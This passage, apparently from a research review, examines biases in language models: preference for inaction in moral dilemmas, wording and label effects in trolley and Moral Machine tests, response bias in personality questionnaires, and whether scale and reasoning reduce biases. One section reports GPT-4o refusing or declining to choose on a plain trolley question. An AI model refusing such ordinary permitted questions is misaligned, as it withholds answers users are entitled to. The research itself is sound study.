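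The models' disapproval is stronger than people's, but whether it is hypocritical depends on what the models believe about nurses. Suppose that 50% of the men and 25% of the women in a hospital are doctors, the rest are nurses, and 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses have performed surgery. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who has performed surgery is a doctor is 97% for a man and 91% for a woman, so Person X is right. If no nurse has performed surgery, both probabilities are 100% and Person X is wrong.

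The models' answers matched the second view. When Vitali and Banaji asked them directly what share of nurses perform surgery, the models answered exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials. Rating Person X's statement as inaccurate is consistent with that answer, but the answer doesn't require the lowest possible rating for fairness.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by replacing the surgeons with people who had carved a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, which people outside the relevant professions sometimes do. This makes Person X's reasoning more defensible, and human participants judged it more leniently, but both models still condemned it strongly. An exaggerated dislike of statements that sound sexist would explain this better than a mistake about probability would.

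Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would judge more harshly than GPT-4o, because Anthropic trains Claude partly with AI raters that apply a written set of principles. The result matched their prediction. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't test their base versions, so it can't show that the principles caused the difference.

### Why bias profiles can still follow the base model

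These results seem to conflict with the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that bias profiles follow the base model more than the instruction data. The same group had earlier favoured fine-tuning as the cause. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky, Rosenfeld and Belinkov reported that instruction-tuned models showed stronger biases than their base versions, including belief bias and the certainty effect, which is an extra preference for outcomes that are guaranteed. The later paper repeated this comparison for two models, using the developers' own fine-tuned versions:

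| Measure | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | +0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | +0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.03 | +0.39 |

Every score moved further from zero after fine-tuning, so the 2024 result holds for the size of these biases. But two of OLMo's scores became negative, while all of T5's became more positive. OLMo's −0.32 is a reversed bias that appeared with fine-tuning. The reversal was only partial, since OLMo had a strong human-like score for invalid arguments.

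Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning tests whether the training changes its biases. Swapping instruction data between base models tests whether the base model or the instruction data better predicts the differences among fine-tuned models. On valid arguments, fine-tuning made the bias visible, but its direction followed the base model.

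The two lines of work also measure different things. Itzhak and colleagues compared whole bias profiles, mostly from business-like decisions, and did not vary preference fine-tuning, where rewards for caution or virtue would most likely enter. The Llama comparison tested two biases in moral dilemmas, and its chat model had also gone through preference fine-tuning. A model could therefore get its general bias profile from its base model and its preference for inaction from the ratings used in preference fine-tuning.

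### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers would have to vary both the base model and the ratings in the same experiment to decide between these explanations. They could give base models from several families the same instruction tuning, then further train three copies of each, one with ratings that favour inaction, one with ratings that favour action, and one with ratings balanced between the two. Each combination would need several random seeds, since the direction of some of OLMo's biases changed with the seed.

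After every stage, the researchers would give the models the same moral dilemmas, varying the default action and the meaning of "yes" separately, and test them for some of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured. They would also include questions with obvious answers to check whether the base models can do the task at all.

If ratings cause the preference for inaction, it should appear in every model family after cautious ratings, weaken after balanced ones and become a preference for action after the opposite ones. If the base model determines the direction of the bias, the differences between families should remain under all three sets of ratings. If instruction tuning is enough to produce the preference, it should appear before any ratings are used. If narrowing is the explanation, the most common answer to each question should stay the same throughout and only become more frequent.

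This takes little compute with small models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* fine-tuned 14 base models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and OLMo families on Centaur's training data. Each took 3 to 49 hours on a single GPU. Testing those models on the dilemmas, alongside their base and chat versions, would show whether the Llama 3.1 result holds in other families.

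## How much do wording and answer format account for?

Changing the wording or the answer format can make a model go from rarely endorsing an action to always endorsing it. Some apparent biases result entirely from one way of asking the question, so they don't need to be explained by imitation or fine-tuning. Others persist when the question changes. Most published reversals haven't been tested with enough variations to show which kind they are.

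### One lever, six wordings

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99% of its answers, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. They asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge actions by their overall consequences.

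Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. The original prompt only named the problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a "Yes" or "No" with the number of deaths. Himmelreich then collected 100 answers from each model to this prompt and to several variations. These are the shares that endorsed pulling the lever:

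| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I...?" (original) | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Original, with "No or Yes" for "Yes or No" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| "Should you...?" | 38% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| "Is it morally permissible...?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| "Should I...?", with the case described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Should I NOT...?" ("no" means pull) | 55% | 9% | 100% | 89% |

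The first row shows an apparent strong preference for inaction in GPT-4o but not in the other three models. This difference disappears when the prompt describes the case. It also disappears when the question is about permissibility, but the described version is the better comparison because it keeps "Should I", and an action can be permissible without being what one should do.

GPT-4o mini's answers look as consistent as o3-mini's in every row but the last, where "yes" means leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o mini still answered "yes" 91% of the time there, while o3-mini switched completely from "yes" to "no". GPT-4o mini doesn't answer "yes" to everything, since it nearly always answered "no" when Himmelreich asked whether to push somebody off a bridge. It may have failed to process the "NOT" in the question.

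### Refusals counted as answers

Most of GPT-4o's answers to the original prompt were neither "yes" nor "no". Of the 100 answers, 14 said "yes", 17 said "no", 48 discussed the problem without choosing and 21 were refusals. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of all answers but in 45% of those that made a choice. Counting every answer except "yes" as a vote for inaction would produce an 86% preference for doing nothing.

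Himmelreich thinks the figure is low because asking for advice triggers safety refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the described version also asks for advice and GPT-4o never refused it. With "Should you...?", only 3% of its answers failed to choose, but 59% said "no". Naming the problem without describing it seems to matter at least as much. Some of the evasive answers reasonably asked which version of the trolley problem the user meant.

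Even the number of refusals depends on how the answers are coded. In an earlier set of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o often apologised for not giving a simple answer and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich counted 13.7% refusals when he put such answers in a separate category, and 43.6% when he didn't.

Other researchers leave refusals out or press for a choice, as in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*. Leaving refusals out can change which models a study covers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, excluded Llama 2 13B because it answered most of their dilemmas by saying it couldn't choose, although they considered this the ideal response.

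Answers also varied by date. On March 5, GPT-4o endorsed the lever in 30.3% of 1,000 answers to the original prompt. Nine days later, the same model version with the same settings endorsed it in 14% of 100 answers. The drop is too large for sampling error to explain, since the second figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the first stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the session.

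The main change was that GPT-4o more often made no choice, which rose from 49% to 69% of answers. Among answers that did make a choice, the share endorsing pulling the lever fell from 59% to 45%, but the second figure is based on 31 answers, so this drop could be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software around the model, such as its safety filters. The identifier that OpenAI returns with each answer might have confirmed this, but he hadn't recorded it.

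### The footbridge results did not converge

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. Here, better wording did not bring the four models together. The table gives the share of answers that endorsed pushing, with the share of refusals in brackets where it exceeds 5%:

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
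| "Should I...?" (original) | 0% | 7% | 2% (86%) | 5% (55%) |
| Original, with "No or Yes" for "Yes or No" | 0% | 0% | 2% (52%) | 6% (28%) |
| "Is it morally permissible...?" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |
| "Should I...?", with the case described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% (30%) |

GPT-4o rejected pushing under all of these wordings and supported pulling the described lever in 100% of answers. Together, these results count against a general reluctance to recommend action, at least in these two famous cases. GPT-4o mini rejected pushing under three wordings but called it permissible in 92% of answers. These answers may be consistent, because one can think an action permissible and still advise against it.

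The two reasoning models were more willing to endorse pushing than GPT-4o, which partly supports Pfeffer and colleagues. But the size of the difference depends on the wording. When the prompt described the case, o3 endorsed pushing in 61% of the answers that made a choice, but when the prompt named the case and asked whether pushing was permissible, it did so in only 9%. No single row can therefore be taken as these models' "true" view of the footbridge. Himmelreich tested only OpenAI models, the newest from April 2025.

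### When "Case 1" becomes "(A)"

Labels can have as much influence as wording. In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), Awad and colleagues asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. People tended to favour humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, labelling the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". He found that the models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but might be more uncompromising, which would exaggerate a human tendency.

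Oh and Demberg reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B with 50,000 dilemmas, then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed, although the dilemmas were the same.

A model that always picks one label should show no preferences at all. It did because Takemoto's program had distributed the options unevenly. In dilemmas that set pets against humans, choosing Case 1 saved the pets 75% of the time. Consider a program that picks a label without reading the dilemma:

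| Label it always picks | Pets saved | Humans saved | Apparent preference for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ("Case 1" or "(A)") | 75% | 25% | −51 points |
| Second ("Case 2" or "(B)") | 25% | 75% | +51 points |

The exact shares are 75.5% and 24.5%. The program would appear to reverse human values under one label and to have an ordinary human preference under the other. The problem was worse for the comparison between swerving and driving straight on. One always came under Case 1 and the other under Case 2, so a preference for action or inaction looked the same as a preference for a label.

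The imbalance explains some of Takemoto's results better than others. With his original labels, Llama 2 7B chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. If that lean was the same in every dilemma, it would have added only about 3 points to an apparent preference, compared with 51 for a model that always picks the same label.

Oh and Demberg then rebuilt the dilemmas with the options evenly distributed and changed labels, order, punctuation and other details. In the largest model they put through these changes, Llama 3.1 70B, some preferences held up much better than others. For each change, they compared three answers, one to the original prompt and one to the changed prompt under each pair of labels, and counted how often the three weren't all the same:

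| Difference between the two groups | Dilemmas with differing answers |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Physical fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Three random answers to a two-option question will not all be the same 75% of the time, so the rates around 50% that Oh and Demberg treat as a sign of guessing are below chance. Only the figure for gender is close to chance. The figures for preferring humans and larger groups are well below it. These are also the two human-like preferences that Takemoto found in most models, so his broad conclusion partly holds. The conclusions about age, fitness and gender have less support.

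As a control, the experiment included cases where one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in 99.7% of these cases when the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and in 97.7% when they were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", so it understood the task. Llama 2 7B scored 90.9% and 53.0%, so its answers to the harder dilemmas meant very little with the second pair of labels.

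Oh and Demberg conclude from the changing answers that the models can't do complex moral reasoning. But the answers could also change because the models have no preference between the groups. A model that gives no weight to physical fitness still has to name one group, so even a small preference for a label will decide its answer. In that case, the answer wouldn't be evidence of a value or of a failure to reason. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

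### Labels, positions and scales

The first option usually has the first label, so a preference for "(A)" looks the same as a preference for the first position. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing cultural values, reviews evidence that labels matter more than positions. It also reports that the preference remains when researchers tell a model that the order is random or ask it to reason step by step.

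Newer models can be less sensitive to order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in six models, with GPT-5-mini as the main exception. GPT-5-mini favoured the last option by up to 23.3 percentage points when it had to answer "yes" or "no", but favoured the first by up to 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. A correction for order based on one answer format could therefore increase the bias in another.

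Whether a model chooses between two answers or uses a scale also affects its judgments. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked several models to judge value statements and the sentiment of texts. The models gave negative judgments more often when they had two options than when they answered on a continuous scale. A model's lean towards "no" on yes-or-no questions may therefore shrink on a scale, even if its opinion stays the same.

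### Separating a trait from a lean

Psychologists have long had a method for separating what a questionnaire is supposed to measure from how a person uses its answer scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied it to 56 instruction-tuned models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2.

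They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, with answers from 20,993 people for comparison. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and choices between gambles, and 1,507 people had completed them. Their model of a single answer is:

- x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The symbols mean:

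- x is the answer, for example on a scale from 1 to 5;
- m is the midpoint of that scale, here 3;
- k is +1 if a high answer means more of the trait (a forward-worded item) and −1 if it means less (a reverse-worded item);
- θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale;
- b is the response bias, which is positive for a lean towards high answers and negative for a lean towards low ones;
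- ε (epsilon) is random error in that one answer.

Take a respondent with fairly high neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, and a slight lean towards agreeing. Let θ be 4, b be 0.5 and ε be zero:

- "I worry about things": 3 + (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 4.5
- "I keep my cool": 3 − (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 2.5

Half the difference between the two answers is 1, and adding the midpoint, 3, recovers the trait, 4. The average of the answers is 3.5, and subtracting the midpoint recovers the bias, 0.5. This method extends balanced wording from yes-or-no questions to a scale.

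The respondent would score 4.5 on a questionnaire with only forward-worded items and 3.5 on one with only reverse-worded items, because psychologists subtract reverse-worded answers from 6 before adding them up (6 − 2.5 = 3.5). The choice of items therefore changes the apparent trait by one point, twice the size of the bias.

For gambles, k indicates whether the risky option is labeled A or B. Someone who prefers risk picks the risky option under either label, while someone who prefers the letter B picks B even when it is the safe option.

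### Why the correlation changes sign

Meyer and colleagues didn't need to know any respondent's true trait to tell which of the two, trait or bias, was behind the differences. They compared each respondent's average answer to the forward-worded items with the average answer to the reverse-worded ones. In this invented example, the people differ only in the trait and the models only in the bias:

| Respondent | θ | b | Forward-worded average | Reverse-worded average |
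|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

People who agree more that they worry tend to agree less that they keep their cool. The correlation between answers to these two kinds of item would be −1 if respondents differed only in the trait being measured, and +1 if they differed only in how high they tend to answer, whatever the item. Real respondents differ in both ways, so the correlation falls somewhere in between. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models.

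If trait and bias are independent, and each average covers enough items for the random errors to cancel out, the correlation ρ (rho) depends only on how much respondents vary in each:

- ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)
- share of the variation due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five personality traits, response bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. For neuroticism, that share is (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, in people and (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, in models.

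Five of the models gave the same number to every personality item. Excluding these five lowers the models' correlations, but the correlations remain between +0.55 and +0.74. Difficulty with the word "not" doesn't explain the result either, since the correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-worded items without negation.

The same bias can make a poor test look reliable. Researchers often check whether a test's items measure the same trait by seeing if the answers correlate. On instruments with few or no reverse-worded items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 across models, which would normally suggest a well-measured trait. On instruments where half the items were reverse-worded, it was about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-worded items predicted this measure of consistency almost perfectly in models (r = −0.95) but much less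 well in people (r = −0.41). Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in all ten combinations of prompt and answer method they tried.

### What the 81% to 90% covers

These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of each answer that comes from bias. If every model leaned towards high answers by the same amount, or had a trait to the same degree, the correlation wouldn't change. The result therefore mainly weakens claims that one model is more neurotic or more cautious than another. Claims that models in general differ from people depend more on the bias estimates for individual models, which were smaller on average in the proprietary models than in the open ones, but still larger than in the average person.

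In the gambling task that used written descriptions, the label of the risky option changed together with whether the gamble was about gains or losses. If the risky option was B for gains and A for losses, someone who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as prospect theory predicts, would pick A every time and appear to have a label bias. This matters for claims about losses because Meyer and colleagues can't tell this well-known human pattern from a habit of choosing one letter. The personality results don't have this problem.

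The models' biases went in both directions. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning isn't the source, because training to please users should push all models towards agreement. But developers train their models differently, so fine-tuning could push some towards high answers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so whether fine-tuning is the source remains an open question.

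### A test for a claimed reversal

Before calling a result a reversed bias, researchers should check whether it survives four changes:

1. Swap the labels, so that each option appears under each one.
2. Swap the order of the options.
3. Reverse the wording, so that the same opinion calls for the opposite answer.
4. Let the model answer in its own words.

Suppose a model has to choose between a default and an alternative, and a fair test would split its choices evenly. It picks the default 30% of the time when the default is option A and 60% when it is option B. The average is 45%, only 5 points below an even split, and the lean towards B is 15 points. A researcher who always made the default option A would report an aversion to defaults of 20 points, most of it due to the label. (These numbers are invented.)

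Moving the default option from A to B usually also moves it from first to second place, so averaging over both versions removes any tendency to favor a particular letter or position. Separating the two effects requires listing B before A, an unusual layout that can confuse a model. On Oh and Demberg's dilemmas with an obvious answer, that layout lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 97.7% to 79.2%.

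Reversed questions need similar care. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on whether a conclusion holds. The models were right in 68% to 71% of cases with five ordinary wordings of the question, but in only 29% with "Does it not follow that...?" Opposites such as "true" and "false" are safer than an added "not", though Braun's results show that a model can misread "disagree" too. Including a few questions with obvious answers in every format would reveal such misreadings.

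Free-text answers remove the labels, but someone must then decide what each one recommends. Researchers should let the model refuse or give an undecided answer, and should report these responses separately.

### Which cases have passed

No reversed bias is known to have passed all four checks. The main candidates have these gaps:

| Claimed reversal | Evidence in its favour | Main check still missing |
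|---|---|---|
| Four small models ask less for a mug than they would pay | They named their own prices, so labels and order played no part | Prompts without "minimum" and "maximum" |
| Gemma 3 and GPT-4o give objections too much weight | Gemma 3 12B rarely changed a hidden answer without an objection, so a fixed lean towards one letter can't explain it | Reversed wording and free-text answers |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges too many hotel reviews fake | It did so under two of three prompts | Swapped order of "lying" and "telling the truth" |
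| Gemini 2.0 Flash favours action in moral dilemmas | Lee and colleagues reversed the default in every dilemma | Questions in which "no" means acting |
| Llama 3 70B avoids a familiar applicant | The effect was close to the largest possible | The familiar applicant in other positions |

The result on objections is the strongest of these because three models showed the effect and the comparison itself rules out the simplest response bias. The mug prices were free answers, as required, but closely related models showed the human pattern on other questions about ownership.

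Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" in Huang's tests is itself a response bias, so it needs a different standard. It is the opposite of people's tendency to agree in surveys, known as acquiescence, but people haven't answered Huang's questions, so it isn't yet an established reversal.

Some results in the human direction also persisted under some changes in wording or format. Llama 3.1 70B changed only 4% of its choices between humans and pets when Oh and Demberg swapped the contents of the two options, but 54% when they listed the second label first. The exaggerated preference for inaction in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* persisted under logically equivalent rewording and in a new set of everyday dilemmas. Huang collected free-text answers, but his scores don't measure a preference for doing nothing, so they don't show whether this bias persists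 in that format.

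## Do larger models and longer reasoning remove the differences?

Larger and newer models make far fewer errors on problems with a right answer. On questions of preference, such as how much risk to take, they haven't become more rational as steadily, and longer reasoning hasn't reliably reduced biases. A model that loses a human bias also becomes less like people, who still have it.

### Intuitive errors that came and went

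In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave a series of models 200 problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Most were new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles. In one, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock in 264 days, and the model has to say how long it took to cover half the rock. The tempting answer is 132 days, but the correct one is 263. Other problems contained a false assumption, such as a question about where whales have their gills.

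The smallest models, such as GPT-1, mostly gave answers that were neither tempting nor correct. Larger models began to make the human mistake of giving the tempting answer. LLaMA did so on 63% of the problems, and the last version of GPT-3 on 83%. The mistake then largely disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which answered 79.5% and 97% of the problems correctly, compared with 10.5% for GPT-3.

Asking GPT-3 to think step by step only raised its share of correct answers on the puzzles from 5% to 18%. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that OpenAI trained the later models to reason in steps, but OpenAI hadn't published the details. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests.

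### Beliefs became more rational, preferences more human-like

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 classic questions and collected 100 answers to each. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence, and six were about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. The researchers sorted each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or other.

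One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count choosing the safe option in both as rational.

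The best models of each family did well on beliefs but often had human-like preferences:

| Model | Belief questions answered mostly rationally | Preference questions answered mostly as people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

The older Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions, and the older Claude 2 mostly human-like on only one preference question. Across all four families, the share of answers in each category changed by this many percentage points:

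| Comparison | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer minus older models | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| Larger minus smaller models | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 |

The last figure (+22) isn't statistically significant, and six preference questions are limited evidence of a general trend. The comparison by size is also doubtful for OpenAI's models. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o is newer and scores slightly higher on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

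Their sorting also hides reversed biases. A model that gambles in the first part of the $1,500 question and plays safe in the second shows the reverse of the human pattern, but they count its answer as "other". They also count gambling in both parts as "other", although standard economic theory allows a consistent taste for risk. On a question about people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, every answer from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was "other", and the category alone doesn't show whether any of them were reversals.

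### Why beliefs and preferences might diverge

Bini and colleagues conjecture that more training data and computing power may help large models find the statistically correct answer to belief questions. They also conjecture that newer models may be more human-like on preference questions because developers rely more on human feedback when training them.

The first conjecture is plausible, since belief questions mostly have answers that a model can calculate. The second is weaker, because all 12 models had some training on human feedback, and the much broader comparison by Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually makes models less like people. Another possibility is that the training text treats the two kinds of question differently. Textbooks that describe the Linda problem usually explain why the common answer is wrong, whereas textbooks on gambles may present people's choices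 as reasonable tastes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The same divergence partly appeared in two more realistic tasks. In one, models saw a chart of a quantity over time and forecast its next values. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. A forecaster who thinks the fraction is 0.6 would say 30. People tend to overestimate the fraction, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The three larger models were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead, but overestimated it, as people do, when forecasting five steps ahead.

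In the other task, models decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart. People invest more when the visually striking parts of the chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues found that larger models were more human-like than smaller ones, but mostly because their reversed effect was weaker. For Gemini, the estimated effect of striking returns was −0.030 in the smaller model and about −0.008 in the larger one. Only Claude 3 Opus, at about +0.017, had an effect in the same direction as people.

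These models date from 2022 to 2024, and later results don't clearly continue the trend in preferences. Most of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested in June 2026 showed hardly any loss aversion.

### The effect of size in 45 models

Knipper and colleagues tested many more models, up to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their range of 17.8% to 57.3% runs from the average of the least biased model, o4-mini, to that of the most biased, Qwen2.5 0.5B. The Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly because it comes in seven sizes (in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network):

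| Size | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 57.3% | 54.4% | 40.5% | 38.9% | 33.7% | 30.6% | 30.6% |

The improvement stops at 32 billion parameters, and it doesn't extend to every bias. Biased answers to framing questions fell from 70% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 44% in the largest. But on questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people is the therapist based on their clothes, biased answers rose from 57% to 60%.

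Knipper and colleagues also say that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That number equals the gap in percentage points between o4-mini and Qwen2.5 0.5B (57.3 − 17.8). These two models differ in much more than size, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed o4-mini's size, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of size.

Adding detail to the prompt reduced biased answers slightly on average, from 39.0% with the shortest prompts to 34.5% with the most detailed. Availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because an example comes easily to mind, fell the most, by 14.9 points. Overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook their circumstances, increased with more detail. The abstract gives this increase as up to 8.8%, but in the published scores it is 14.4 points between the shortest prompts and those of medium detail.

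All these percentages count an irrelevant answer as unbiased, so models that fail to understand the question score too well. They would also count a reversed bias as resistance to bias.

### Models trained to reason

The same data allow a comparison between reasoning models and ordinary models of the same size. The "R1" models below are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1:

| Ordinary model | Biased answers | Reasoning model | Biased answers |
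|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | R1 Qwen 7B | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | R1 Llama 8B | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33.7% | R1 Qwen 14B | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.6% | R1 Qwen 32B | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.6% | QwQ 32B | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.0% | R1 Llama 70B | 26.2% |

Reasoning models did much better than non-reasoning models at 32 billion parameters but no better at 7 or 70 billion. QwQ 32B gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5 32B on all eight biases, and its advantage on stereotypes (19 points) was nearly as large as on framing (22 points). This result does not fit Knipper and colleagues' conclusion that training for reasoning helps only with framing.

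Reasoning models also had mixed results in the hotel-review experiment.

### Giving the same model more time

A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in its training as well as in how long it reasons. Kraishan therefore varied the amount of reasoning within each model, requesting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text). The models often didn't follow these limits, as the average number of tokens they used shows:

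| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude reasoned noticeably more as the limit rose. GPT-5.1's reasoning was in effect either on or off, and reasoning can't be switched off in the other two models. Kraishan compared those two with ordinary models from the same families and based the main analysis on the tokens the models used, not on the limits.

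More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model, or reliably change any of the six biases: anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan). On a scale from 0 to 1, biases were on average 0.031 larger in the reasoning versions than in the versions they were compared with (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The increase could be due to chance, but the interval suggests that any reduction would be small.

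The doubt about Kraishan's scoring formula doesn't affect this result, because the size of a score doesn't depend on its sign. It does affect the reported directions, including the finding that only anchoring was human-like, at +0.163. Kraishan also asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be due to chance. With five items per bias and few calls above 3,000 tokens, the study can't rule out a benefit for particular biases or from much longer reasoning.

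Other evidence suggests that reasoning can help. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how a model's own values influence answers that should be neutral, and found less of this bias in two tasks when the researchers raised the reasoning effort. According to the same paper, simply comparing answers given after short and long reasoning is misleading, because the bias may itself cause the difference in length. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with lower bias on eight of nine estimation questions, but most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate came out on the side they disfavoured.

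Reasoning can also strengthen an error. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the open model gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" of that year without any new evidence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing between options. The estimated preference for one position grew in three models and reversed in the fourth. Their choices also generally became less random, which may have increased these estimates.

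### GPT-5 on combined probabilities

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used questions that people had answered shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each person had estimated the chances of Trump or Biden winning certain states, alone and in combination. GPT-5 answered 553 times, each time given the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

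The chance that Trump wins both Ohio and Missouri can't exceed his chance of winning Ohio alone, and the chance that he wins at least one of them can't be lower. The researchers counted how often answers broke each rule:

| Error | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" rated likelier than one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "At least one" rated less likely than one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

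GPT-5's errors were also less severe. People rated "both" as more likely than either part in about 37% of their errors of the first kind, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5. The two tests count any violation, even one of a single percentage point, and most of GPT-5's were small.

These are estimates, so they could show a reversal, unlike answers to the two-option Linda problem. If Trump has a 90% chance of winning each of two states, his chance of winning both must be at least 80%. An answer of 70% would be too low, which is the opposite of the human error. The scores count only errors in the human direction.

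The instructions were to give first impressions, and the prompt included only the last seven answers, to imitate human memory. But GPT-5 ran with its default medium reasoning effort, so it could still reason before each answer. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of reasoning.

### GPT-5.2 on the order of evidence

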